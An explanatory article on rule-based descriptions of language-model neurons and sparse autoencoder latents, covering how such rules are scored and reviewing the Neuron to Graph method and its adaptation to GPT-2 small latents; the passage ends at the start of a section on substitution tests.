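# Token-pattern graphs, n-gram rules and decision trees that reproduce neuron activations

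## Neurons, dictionary latents and how a rule is scored

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers repeatedly rewrites that list, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. Some of these numbers follow rules simple enough to write down, such as "high when the current token is *weather*". Anyone can run such a rule on new text and compare its predictions with what the network computes, so a rule is easier to refute than an English description of the same number.

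### Neurons and latents

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) writes a neuron's activation as σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of numbers at the current token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a fixed curve that flattens most negative inputs to zero or close to it. The neuron has one activation at each token. It multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the model's running state, which later layers build on. Because attention has already mixed in earlier text, the activation can depend on anything up to and including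 the current token, but not on later text.

Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one with a different combination of neurons, and a single neuron is part of several combinations.

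A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small network that rewrites the model's internal state x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and the SAE's list of directions is its dictionary. Each f(x) is the activation of one latent, the dictionary entry for that direction. Training pushes the sum towards x and penalises the use of many latents at once, so nearly all the f's are zero at any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, control the number of active latents directly by keeping the k largest activations at each token and setting the rest to zero.

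A "unit" is either a neuron or a latent, and it fires when its activation exceeds a stated threshold. Bricken and colleagues say that a good decomposition into latents would let people monitor a running model for a particular latent, change the model's behaviour by changing the latent's value, or design inputs that make it fire. All of these uses need a correct account of when the latent fires. For example, if a latent labelled "medical advice" also fires on recipes and misses half the medical advice, an alarm based on it would be unreliable.

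Most of this work moved from neurons to latents for a few years, but some has recently moved back. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that carry a particular behaviour, in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of neurons were as small and as faithful as those made of SAE latents. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. In a test on state capitals, changing one neuron's activation made the model answer most questions with the state instead of its capital. Unlike neurons, SAEs reconstruct the model's state imperfectly and require additional training, as Arora and colleagues point out.

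Gurnee and colleagues had earlier reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. They found that only 1–5% of the neurons in their models recur when the same model is retrained from a different random start. Both findings can hold, because a hundred neurons may together account for a behaviour without each having a trigger that can be described in one line. Arora and colleagues say the approach still needs better automatic descriptions of neurons. Researchers have studied explicit rules for both neurons and dictionary latents.

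### What a rule can look like

The simplest rule is a list of tokens. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in Meta's OPT-66B that detects four tokens: *weather* and *Weather*, each with and without a leading space. A token lookup table also assigns each token a number. In the version that *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses for comparison, this number is the highest activation seen on that token, regardless of context.

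An n-gram rule also uses the tokens just before the current one. For example, it might fire on *stop* only when it directly follows *don't*. Long n-grams soon become brittle. Foote and colleagues also tried storing the five preceding tokens word for word, but a rule like that rarely matches anything, so it produces few false matches. Wildcards make a rule less strict. The pattern *as [any token] as* fires on the last word of "as soon as" and "as tall as", but it misses "as far away as", where the gap is one token too long.

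Regular expressions, the notation programmers use to search text, remove that limit. They can allow gaps of any length, and because they work on characters, they can match parts of tokens and patterns that cross token boundaries. For example, `(19|20)\d\d` matches any year from 1900 to 2099. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar notation but also allows matching by meaning. In its language, `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color", while `[:field color:]` matches "red", "blue" and so on. The paper's tests use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to determine what counts as a colour. A semantic regex is therefore closer to a prose label than to a rule that a computer can run by matching strings.

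A skip-gram is two items in a fixed order, any distance apart. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) shows a latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small that fires on *then* when *If* came earlier. A regular expression could also express this rule, but a skip-gram can use a latent as one of its items, so "[Canadian city] … speaks" is a valid rule if some latent fires on Canadian cities. Only first-layer rules translate directly into tokens. Evaluating the latents in higher-layer rules requires running part of the model.

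The last kind of rule is the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A tree for a text unit might ask whether the current token is *percent* and, if it is, whether the previous token is a number. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fits trees to the neurons of a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. A typical condition is "C0 is blank and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". Each path to a high prediction joins its conditions with AND, and the tree joins these paths with OR. Trees can also express NOT, and a regression tree gives a number at the end of each path instead of a yes or no. Singh and colleagues allow at most four questions per path, so their trees cannot express the rule for a neuron that needs five facts to hold at once.

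How much a decision tree can express depends on what its nodes can test. If they can test only which token is at a given nearby position, the tree is a wildcard n-gram with ANDs, ORs and NOTs. A tree whose nodes test the state of a game board can express much more, because a single test can summarize many earlier moves.

### Precision, recall and variance explained

When a rule predicts whether a unit fires on each token of a test text, precision is the share of its predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that it predicts. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary image neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "pet" scores 1 on both measures. "Animal" also has perfect recall, but its precision is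 0.5 because half the animals aren't pets. "Dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, since it misses the cat.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low when either one is low. A rule with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.55.

These scores need a threshold for firing, and the studies set it differently. Voita and colleagues count any non-zero activation, a natural choice in OPT because its neurons are exactly zero when off. For their on/off trees, Singh and colleagues require an activation above a tenth of the neuron's maximum. Foote and colleagues require more than half. A high threshold makes firing easier to predict if a unit's strongest activations follow a simple pattern and its weaker ones don't.

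Variance explained avoids the threshold by comparing a rule with the activations themselves. Take a yes-or-no rule that matches a share p of all tokens. The best prediction it supports is the average activation of the matched tokens wherever it matches, and the average of the remaining tokens everywhere else. The spread left inside each group is what the rule fails to explain:

variance explained = 1 − [p·var(matched) + (1 − p)·var(unmatched)] / var(all)

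Gurnee and colleagues run several hundred automated tests on neurons, using a formula for the share of a neuron's activation variance that a rule explains. Suppose a rule matches a fraction p = 0.1 of tokens. The neuron's activation has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4 on matching tokens, and a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.5 on the rest. The average variance within the two groups, weighted by their size, is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85. The variance between the groups is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in means, or 0.09 × 4.8² ≈ 2.07. The total variance is then about 2.92, and the rule explains 1 − 0.85/2.92, or about 71%, of it.

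An on/off rule can predict exactly when a unit fires and still explain less than 100% of the variance, because it doesn't predict how strongly the unit fires. If the activations on the matched tokens stayed the same and the unit were exactly zero on all others, the rule would explain only about 85% of the variance. A regression tree can explain some of the rest. The formula for a tree is the same, with one variance term for each leaf. On new text, where the predicted averages come from the training data, the score can drop below zero, which means that always guessing the unit's overall average would have done better.

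### Why the test text matters

A rule's score also depends on the test text, sometimes more than on the rule. Suppose a unit fires on 1 token in 1,000, which is a normal rate for a latent. One of the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small has 32,768 latents and keeps 32 of them at each token, so the average latent fires on 1 token in 1,024. Suppose also that a rule for this unit catches 80% of the firings and wrongly predicts a firing on 1% of the other tokens.

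On a test set of 1,000 firing and 1,000 non-firing tokens, a rule that scores 800 hits and 10 false alarms has a precision of about 99%. On a million tokens of ordinary text, where the same unit also fires 1,000 times, the same rule again scores 800 hits. But a false alarm on 1% of the other 999,000 tokens adds up to 9,990 false alarms, and precision falls to about 7%. Recall is 80% in both tests, while F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.14 and variance explained, with each firing recorded as 1 and everything else as 0, falls from 65% to 6%.

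In general, for a unit that fires on a share b of the test tokens, a rule with recall r that wrongly fires on a share f of the others has

precision = r·b / [r·b + f·(1 − b)]

When b is small, the false-alarm rate f has to be smaller still, or the false alarms swamp the hits.

Plain accuracy is no help here, because the rule is right on 99.0% of the million ordinary tokens, while a rule that never predicts a firing is right on 99.9%. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper on the same graph method, gives this as the reason for scoring firing and non-firing tokens separately. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on firing and non-firing tokens, has much the same weakness. If a perfect rule for the 1-in-1,000 unit picked up enough false matches to double its predictions, its precision would drop to 0.5, but its balanced accuracy would drop only to 0.9995.

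Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of thought experiment into two checks and tested 18 scores. One check removes a random half of a correct description's matches, and the other adds random false matches until the number of matches doubles. A sound score should drop noticeably in both cases. Five scores passed, including F1 and correlation. For a yes-or-no rule, variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the result applies to it too. Precision and recall each failed one check when used alone. Balanced accuracy dropped noticeably for only 54% of the units when false matches were added.

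How the inputs are sampled matters as much as which score is used. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation on a uniform sample, it detected the false matches for 99.9% of units. When half the sample came from the unit's strongest activations, it detected them for 60%. Gao and colleagues give an example of an error that such sampling can miss. The description "stop" can score highly for a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".

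Studies choose the text for testing rules in three main ways. For each neuron, Foote and colleagues take the 20 training texts with the strongest activations, build the rule on ten and test it on the other ten. Each text is 1,024 tokens long, so the neuron still doesn't fire on most tokens, but every text contains a strong activation. If the unit above fired on 1 token in 50 in such texts, the same rule would have a precision of about 62%. The test leaves out false alarms in the rest of the corpus and texts in which the unit fires only weakly.

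For each latent, Friedman and colleagues build a balanced set from the 100 text prefixes with the highest activations and 100 random prefixes with an activation of zero. They use half of this set for evaluation, which leaves about 50 negative cases. A rule with a 1% false-alarm rate would make no errors on 50 negatives about 60% of the time, so readers can't infer precision on ordinary text from such a score. Friedman and colleagues also assign a precision of 1 to any rule that predicts no firings, which can inflate an average over many latents.

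The hardest test of a rule uses a large sample of ordinary text, where neurons fire at their natural rate. Voita and colleagues use more than 5 million tokens. They say a neuron detects a token if it fires at least 95% of the times the token appears (recall). They call the neuron a token detector if it detects at most five tokens and those tokens account for at least 95% of its firings (precision).

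| Study | Units | What counts as firing | Test material | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foote and colleagues | Neurons, six-layer language model | Above half the neuron's maximum | Held-out half of the 20 strongest texts | Precision, recall, F1 |
| Gao and colleagues | SAE latents, GPT-2 small | Any non-zero activation | For recall, up to 16 randomly chosen firings | Precision, recall, F1 |
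| Friedman and colleagues | SAE latents of attention heads, GPT-2 small | Active or not; positives are the strongest cases | Balanced: strongest and zero-activation prefixes | Precision, recall, F1 |
| Boggust and colleagues | SAE latents, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B | Whether the example activates the latent | Activating and random examples | Balanced accuracy, among others |
| Voita and colleagues | Neurons, OPT models | Any non-zero activation | Over 5 million tokens of ordinary text | 95% in both directions |
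| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons, GPT-2 models | No threshold | 100 million tokens of ordinary text | Variance explained |
| Singh and colleagues | Neurons, OthelloGPT | Above a tenth of the maximum (on/off trees only) | Positions from Othello games | Variance explained, F1 |

Scores from different rows can't be compared directly. An F1 of 0.6 on millions of tokens of ordinary text would be better evidence for a rule than an F1 of 0.9 on a balanced sample. The imaginary rule above gets 0.88 on a balanced sample, but more than nine in ten of its predictions on ordinary text are wrong.

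## Token graphs built from the texts that most excite a neuron

Neuron to Graph, or N2G, is a program that writes wildcard n-gram rules for neurons. It takes the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly, cuts each one down to the few words that matter to the activation, and tries other words in their place. It stores the results as a graph that can predict the neuron's activation on new text. Foote and colleagues used it to write a rule for every neuron of a small language model.

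The method grew out of a hackathon project by Alex Foote. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* describes a neuron from that project that responds to what look like figure references in the markup of scientific articles. Its activation was 2.90 on `.](bjc201156f1){#fig1`. Without the opening `.]` it was 0.04, and with *thumb* in place of the long identifier it was 0.02. Changes to the end of the string, such as `{#;` for `{#fig1`, left it at exactly 2.90. Neel Nanda, a judge at the hackathon and later a co-author of N2G, pointed out that such edits are meaningless because a neuron's activation never depends on later text. N2G therefore discards the text after the firing token.

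### From texts to patterns

N2G takes the ten texts for each graph from Neuroscope, Nanda's website, which shows where neurons in a range of models fire most strongly.

In each text, the method finds the token with the highest activation, which Foote and colleagues call the pivot. It deletes the rest of the text and puts the preceding tokens back one by one, nearest first, until the pivot's activation is at least half of what it was in the full text. The remaining text may be only two or three words long.

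N2G then masks each remaining context token in turn, replacing it with a padding token, and measures the pivot's activation again. In the workshop paper, Foote and colleagues define the importance of a token as

importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked) / (activation with the token present)

A token whose removal changes nothing has an importance of 0, and one whose removal silences the neuron has an importance of 1. Tokens above 0.75 count as important, and the others become wildcards. (The longer paper prints the fraction upside down, so that a drop from 4 to 0.4 would score −9 instead of 0.9. Its explanation in words agrees with the workshop version.)

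These thresholds can lose context whose effect builds up gradually. Suppose the pivot alone produces 20% of the full activation, and each of the four tokens before it adds another 20 points. N2G puts back two of those tokens, which brings the activation to 60%, and stops. Masking either one lowers the activation from 60% to 40%, so each has an importance of only 0.33. Both become wildcards, and the rule shrinks to the pivot token, which produces only 20% of the full activation by itself.

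Ten texts contain only a few of the contexts in which a neuron might fire, so N2G also generates new texts. It hides each important context token and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to predict likely substitutes. Unlike the model under study, BERT also uses the words after the gap. The longer paper uses DistilBERT instead, a smaller version of BERT that runs 60% faster. N2G runs each altered text through the model under study and keeps it if the pivot's activation is at least half its value before the swap. Because BERT predicts words that suit the sentence, N2G may miss words that would activate the neuron but look odd there.

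Finally, N2G stores the patterns in a trie, a tree that holds sequences with one item at each node, so that sequences with the same beginning share a branch. In a trie of English words, *car*, *cart* and *care* share the nodes for *c*, *a* and *r*. N2G's trie holds tokens in reverse order. Its top nodes are the tokens on which the neuron fires, their children are the tokens just before those, and so on. A special node marks the end of each pattern and stores the pattern's activation as a fraction of the neuron's highest activation in the training data.

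### A graph worked by hand

Both papers include a graph of a neuron in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) that, according to the figure's caption, fires on *except* after certain other words. The longer paper's main text reverses the roles of *except* and *everyone*, which makes less sense in English. The activations below, and all the context words apart from *everyone*, are invented.

Suppose the neuron's highest activation is 10, and it reaches 8 on *except* in a text that contains "and everyone except Maria apologised". With all context removed, the activation on *except* is 0.6. Putting back *everyone* raises it to 7.2, well over half of 8, so the pruning stops there. Masking *everyone* brings the activation back down to 0.6, so the token's importance is 1 − 0.6/7.2, or about 0.92, which makes it an important token.

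BERT suggests *everything*, *nobody* and *people* for the same position. The activation on *except* is 6.8 after *everything*, 5.1 after *nobody* and 1.2 after *people*. N2G keeps substitutes that leave at least half of 7.2, so it drops *people*. Another text contains "everyone else except", where masking *else* makes hardly any difference. *Else* becomes a wildcard, and the path continues to *everyone*. The trie now looks like this:

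```
except
├── everyone            0.72
├── everything          0.68
├── nobody              0.51
└── [any token]
    └── everyone        0.60
```

In the sentence "They invited everyone except the neighbours," only *except* is a top node, so the prediction for every other token is 0. The token before *except* is *everyone*, which completes a path, so the prediction for *except* is 0.72. This is above the firing threshold of 0.5, so the rule predicts that the neuron fires.

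In "The shop is open daily except on Sundays", the top node matches again. *Daily* isn't one of the listed words, but it matches the wildcard. The token before it would then have to be *everyone*, but it is *open*, so no path is complete and the prediction is 0.

The rule also gives 0 for "Everyone except Tom", because *Everyone* with a capital letter is a different token, and for "everyone in town except", because the wildcard covers only one token. The real neuron may well fire on both. When more than one path matches, the workshop version uses the activation stored on the longest path, and the later version uses the highest activation.

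### Scores against two lookup tables

The model that Foote and colleagues studied has six layers with 3,072 neurons each, 18,432 in total. It was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. N2G took about 48 hours on one Tesla T4 graphics processor to build all the graphs, or about nine seconds per neuron.

Foote and colleagues tested each graph on the ten texts they had set aside. They compared it with the two lookup tables from the previous section, which they built from the same ten training texts as the graph. The table gives averages over all neurons in a layer, in the order N2G / token lookup / 5-gram lookup.

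| Layer | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 / 0.53 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.45 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.89 / 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.65 / 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.36 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.90 / 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.55 / 0.37 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.29 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.85 / 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.45 / 0.23 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.82 / 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.38 / 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.39 / 0.22 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.78 / 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.37 / 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.20 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.81 / 0.26 |

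Foote and colleagues calculated F1 for each neuron before averaging, so the F1 values don't follow from the average precision and recall beside them.

Token lookup predicts a neuron's activation from the current token alone. In layer 0 its F1 is 0.53, more than three quarters of N2G's 0.68. N2G also uses context, and nearly all of the benefit is in precision, which rises from 0.45 to 0.67 in layer 0 and from 0.20 to 0.38 in layer 5. The F1 gain from context is largest in layer 1, at 0.21, and smallest in the last two layers, at 0.10, even though Foote and colleagues' other evidence suggests that neurons in those layers depend on context most.

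N2G's recall also can't exceed the lookup table's. According to the longer paper, BERT's substitutes replace only context tokens, never the pivot. A graph can therefore predict firings only on tokens that the neuron fired on in the ten training texts, and those are the tokens in the lookup table. In layer 5 the table catches 81% of firings. The other 19% occur on tokens that the neuron didn't fire strongly on in the training half, so handling context better wouldn't recover them. Foote and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the falling recall and suggest collecting more texts per neuron.

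The 5-gram table stores context without identifying which parts matter. Its precision is 0.86 to 0.97, so a token that fired in one context nearly always fires when that context recurs. N2G's precision is much lower, so it must be discarding some context that the neuron needs, as Foote and colleagues acknowledge. But the table's recall is only 0.13 to 0.26, because it requires all five preceding tokens to match even if the neuron depends on only one of them. N2G uses pruning and masking to solve this problem, which raises recall to between 0.66 and 0.84.

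The 5-gram table has its best recall in the last layer, which is a little odd. Foote and colleagues' explanation is that later neurons need longer and more specific contexts, so requiring five fixed tokens is less excessive for them. That may be right, but the test texts also overlap with the training texts. A recall of 0.26 means that, for the average layer-5 neuron, about a quarter of the firings in the test texts repeat a run of six tokens from the training texts. Licence notices and other boilerplate could easily cause this. To the extent that the test texts aren't new, the scores of all three methods are higher.

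The workshop paper had reported slightly higher scores for N2G from a sample of 50 neurons per layer, with an F1 of 0.74 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 5. Most scores were lower in the full run, but the trend was the same.

### How much context a neuron needs

Foote and colleagues measured the role of context directly in 100 neurons from each layer by gradually removing the text before the pivot and recording how much of the activation remained. They call this curve an activation trajectory. On average, neurons in the early layers reach most of their activation with only a short stretch of text, while the curves for later layers are shallower and extend over a much longer stretch.

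An individual neuron's activation usually jumps when particular tokens are included in the context and barely changes in between. The average curves are smooth because they combine jumps at many different distances. This helps N2G, which builds rules from specific tokens and wildcards. Such rules suit a neuron that depends on a few specific tokens much better than a neuron that adds up small contributions from a whole paragraph.

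Foote and colleagues show the jumps in a layer-4 neuron that responds to text about reptiles. The five tokens nearest the pivot spell out "category: reptiles", and the curves for different texts are identical over those tokens. Further back, the activation jumps wherever the token *idae* occurs, as at the end of *Gekkonidae*, the scientific name for geckos. The importance scores from the masking step spike at the same tokens.

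The distance to *idae* varies from text to text, and Foote and colleagues say that the neuron's graph ignores this distance. The drawing does, because it leaves out the wildcards and shows *idae* only as an earlier token. But the trie that makes the predictions keeps every wildcard, and each one stands for exactly one token. If *idae* occurs 31 tokens before the pivot in a new text, the path through *idae* matches only if some training text had the same gap. A reader would probably think the graph is more general than the rule Foote and colleagues scored.

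Graphs in later layers are also more complicated. The workshop paper compares a typical layer-0 graph, which has a few firing tokens that need at most one word of context, to a layer-3 graph full of long paths of words from software licences. A person could describe the layer-3 neuron in a few words of English, but N2G has to list the phrases one by one, and it misses any that neither the training texts nor BERT supplied.

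Token graphs work better for patterns that have a fixed form. Foote and colleagues found clear graphs for `if` statements with closing brackets and for import statements in Go and Python. Another graph describes a neuron that fires on either of two tokens, but only in phrases that contain the word *out*, which many different words can precede. The neuron doesn't fire on *out* itself, so a list of the tokens it fires on would omit the one word these phrases share.

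A graph may also have several unconnected pieces. One neuron's graph has three, covering variations on the Dutch *de betrokken*, the English "a fun, over the top" and the Swedish *kollegers berättigade*. Foote and colleagues suggest that such splits could help identify neurons that respond to several unrelated things, though they say this needs more experiments.

### Searching the graphs

Once every neuron has a graph, an ordinary text search can find the neurons that respond to a given word. Searching the original texts would be nearly useless, because most words in a 1,024-token text have nothing to do with the neuron. Prose labels are also harder to search than graphs, because two labels can describe the same thing in different words. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as a firing token, and found a neuron that seems to respond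 to repeated sequences of any kind.

They also compared about 170 million pairs of graphs. In 60 pairs, the graphs shared more than 90% of their context tokens and more than 90% of their firing tokens. In one pair, a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4 had identical graphs.

Foote and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might have such near-duplicates. Superposition may spread one feature over several neurons, or dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off neurons, may have led the model to keep spare copies of important ones. They tested neither explanation. If the copies are real, anyone who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour by switching off neurons has to find all of them.

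Foote and colleagues describe the layer-1 and layer-4 neurons as behaving identically, but they compared only the neurons' graphs. Identical graphs don't prove identical behavior, particularly in layer 4, where the graphs' average precision is 0.39. Correlating the two neurons' activations on ordinary text would show whether they behave the same way.

### Limits of the test

Neuroscope searched 2 billion tokens for the texts that most excite each neuron in models trained on the Pile, according to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023). That is almost 2 million texts of 1,024 tokens, so the 20 that N2G uses are about the top 1 in 100,000. The firing threshold is half the neuron's maximum, so the scores measure only how well a graph predicts the neuron's strongest responses in the texts that excite it most. Foote and colleagues list the exclusion of weaker activations as a limitation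 in the workshop paper.

Foote's later work shows that such a sample can miss a neuron's rarer behaviours. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) collected up to 100 examples for each neuron of GPT-2 small. To get more variety, he took the first ones that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum instead of the strongest. He then grouped them by which parts of the input the neuron responded to. One neuron in layer 7 had six groups. Another had a common behaviour with almost 50 examples for each example of a rare one. If top texts came in the same proportion, a sample of ten would miss the rare behaviour about 82% of the time. All 20 texts would miss it two thirds of the time, and then the graph could get a perfect score without covering it.

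The choice of model also favours N2G. The model's neurons use SoLU, an activation function that Elhage, Hume and colleagues designed to make neurons easier to interpret (*Softmax Linear Units*, 2022). With SoLU, strong activations suppress weak ones in the same layer, so inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. In blinded tests, SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. Foote and colleagues expect N2G to do worse on ordinary models, whose neurons more often respond to several unrelated things.

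Elhage and colleagues found that SoLU alone made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller, and they restored the performance by rescaling the layer's output. They suspect that the rescaling lets the model keep using combinations of small activations to represent things that have no neuron of their own. If so, N2G's test misses some of what the layer does, because it ignores weak activations.

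Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, pose a more basic difficulty because they use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the input instead of one. The neuron passes one sum (the gate) through a curve that flattens most negative values, then multiplies the result by the other sum. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two sums can have four combinations of signs. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examines a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights promote the word *again*. When both sums were positive, the examples with the largest activations showed no obvious pattern. The connection with *again* appeared when both sums were negative, which happened on 17% of tokens. These activations are positive but small, because the curve shrinks a negative gate, so a list of the neuron's top positive activations leaves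 them out. N2G would start from such a list and build its graph from the uninformative examples. Building a separate graph for each combination of signs might work better, but would take four times as much computation.

Exact token matching is probably the easiest of these limits to relax. Foote and colleagues propose comparing token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, so that a path containing *everyone* could also match *everybody*. This should raise recall, but it would also produce more false alarms, and low precision is already the main weakness of the graphs in later layers.

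### Later uses of the graphs

Garde and colleagues put the graphs on a public website called DeepDecipher, along with Neuroscope's texts and GPT-4's written descriptions of neurons in two GPT-2 models. Users can look up a neuron, search for a token, or find neurons with similar graphs, and other programs can request the same data. When the paper came out, the site had N2G graphs for only one of its 25 models, the six-layer model that Foote and colleagues had studied.

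In the paper's sample searches, seven neurons respond to *hello* and none to *hola*, which Garde and colleagues connect with the filtering of the training data for English. Of the eight neurons with *apple* in their graphs, five concern the company, two concern the fruit, and one is ambiguous. The graphs are well suited to this kind of search because they show the context words that distinguish the two meanings.

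The counts are harder to interpret, because common words will turn up in more of the top texts whatever the neurons do. A search for *the* returns 1,976 neurons, about 11% of the model's neurons, while *he* returns 254, *she* 126 and *dream* 4. Garde and colleagues also count neurons for emotion words, with 20 for *love*, 9 for *happy* and none for *morose*, and take this as support for benchmark results on the emotional intelligence of language models, but word frequency would explain the same numbers. A count of zero for *hola* means only that the word didn't make it into any graph, and the model may still have a neuron that fires on it. Garde and colleagues warn that a neuron's strongest examples may not be representative of its general behaviour, and they had not yet tested how useful the site was in practice.

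Foote reused the masking step in an online viewer for GPT-2 small that shows which words in each example a neuron depends on. Gao and colleagues adapted the whole method to SAE latents, because checking a graph for false alarms takes far less compute than using GPT-4 to predict activations from a written description.

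## Token graphs put in place of dictionary latents

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a low-compute way to detect descriptions that are too broad. Overly broad descriptions become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow and each latent fires less often. The team built graphs for the latents of GPT-2 small, scored each graph, and then ran the model with the graphs' predictions in place of the real latents.

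### Graphs built from random firings

The dictionaries represent the state of GPT-2 small at layer 8, about three quarters of the way through the model, on texts of 64 tokens. Gao and colleagues randomly sample up to 16 firings of each latent. As in the original method, they keep the shortest stretch of text that still produces at least half of the activation, and use padding tokens to find the positions that can become wildcards. They describe no counterpart to N2G's BERT step, which suggested substitute words, so these graphs seem to generalise only through wildcards.

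They also check whether the rule depends on absolute position. They add a padding token in front of the text, which moves every other token one place along. If this changes the latent's response, the rule has to include the position. GPT-2 small needs such rules. In most of its layers, the state at the first token is more than ten times as large as at later tokens, and every dictionary the team examined by hand had a latent for that token.

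Another 16 random firings test the graph's recall. This test is harder than the one Foote and colleagues used, which took each neuron's strongest texts and set a threshold of half the maximum, because here any non-zero activation counts and many are weak. For example, one latent that recurs across dictionaries is active on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest activations fall mostly on repetitive text, such as series of dates, chapter numbers and chess notation, but when Gao and colleagues looked at its random firings, they mostly saw no pattern. A rule for repetition would do well on the top examples and badly on the rest.

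A low recall may also mean only that the graph was built from too few examples. Suppose a latent fires equally often on N different tokens, and its graph can fire only on tokens that appeared in its sixteen examples. The expected recall is then at most 1 − (1 − 1/N)¹⁶, which is 81% for 10 tokens, 15% for 100 and under 2% for 1,000. These token counts are realistic, since Gao and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the latents effectively respond to fewer than 100 vocabulary tokens, and some of the others to as many as 1,000.

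### A graph that works and one that fails

The paper shows test passages for two latents. The graph for one of them has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so nearly all the firings it predicts are real, but it misses 44% of the latent's firings. The passages for this latent contain *pranks*, *Prankster* and *Puns*, and the gaming slang *pwn* inside user names such as "mepwn12".

The other graph has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Its passages are full of numbers, including a meal time written as 06h30, the date 04Jul65, timestamps from a chat log and the page reference 00260076. Gao and colleagues don't explain the failure, but it probably happens because times and serial numbers rarely repeat exactly, so a graph that stores particular digits misses nearly every new one. The short digit strings it does store also appear in unrelated numbers. In one passage, for example, the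 graph predicts a firing on *0001* in the middle of a web address.

A regular expression can match any two digits, but a token graph has to use either particular numbers or a wildcard that matches every token in the vocabulary. Adding digit classes to token graphs might not help with this latent, though, because the passages don't make clear which numbers it ignores.

### Which dictionaries are easiest

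Graphs work best on dictionaries with many latents, few of which are active at each token. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, offer a likely reason. They fed GPT-2 small every vocabulary token on its own and counted how many strongly activated each latent at layer 8. Latents in larger dictionaries responded to fewer tokens. Common tokens and phrases make up so much of the training text that an SAE reduces its error most by representing them well, and a large dictionary has room for latents devoted to a single token. These single-token latents are the easiest for a graph to reproduce and probably the least interesting.

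Gao and colleagues compared their TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations, with ReLU SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty instead. With the same number of latents and similar sparsity, graphs for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of graphs for ReLU latents and slightly lower precision (over 0.9 times), which gave a better F1. They take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious firings. TopK sets many weak activations to zero, so the test excludes activations that would count as firings in a ReLU SAE.

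*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds a gap in the same direction with rules fixed in advance, such as "the token begins with b". Across 36 SAEs and 26 letters, the latent chosen to represent a letter approximately matched that letter's tokens in 9% of cases for TopK and 2% for ReLU. Most often, the latent fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens, but the full set of tokens it fired on was 2.7 times as large as the letter's set, so roughly two thirds of them began with something else.

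### Running the model on the rules

Precision and recall score each latent separately and don't measure how strongly it fires. The substitution test measures how well the whole model works when the graphs replace all the latents at once.

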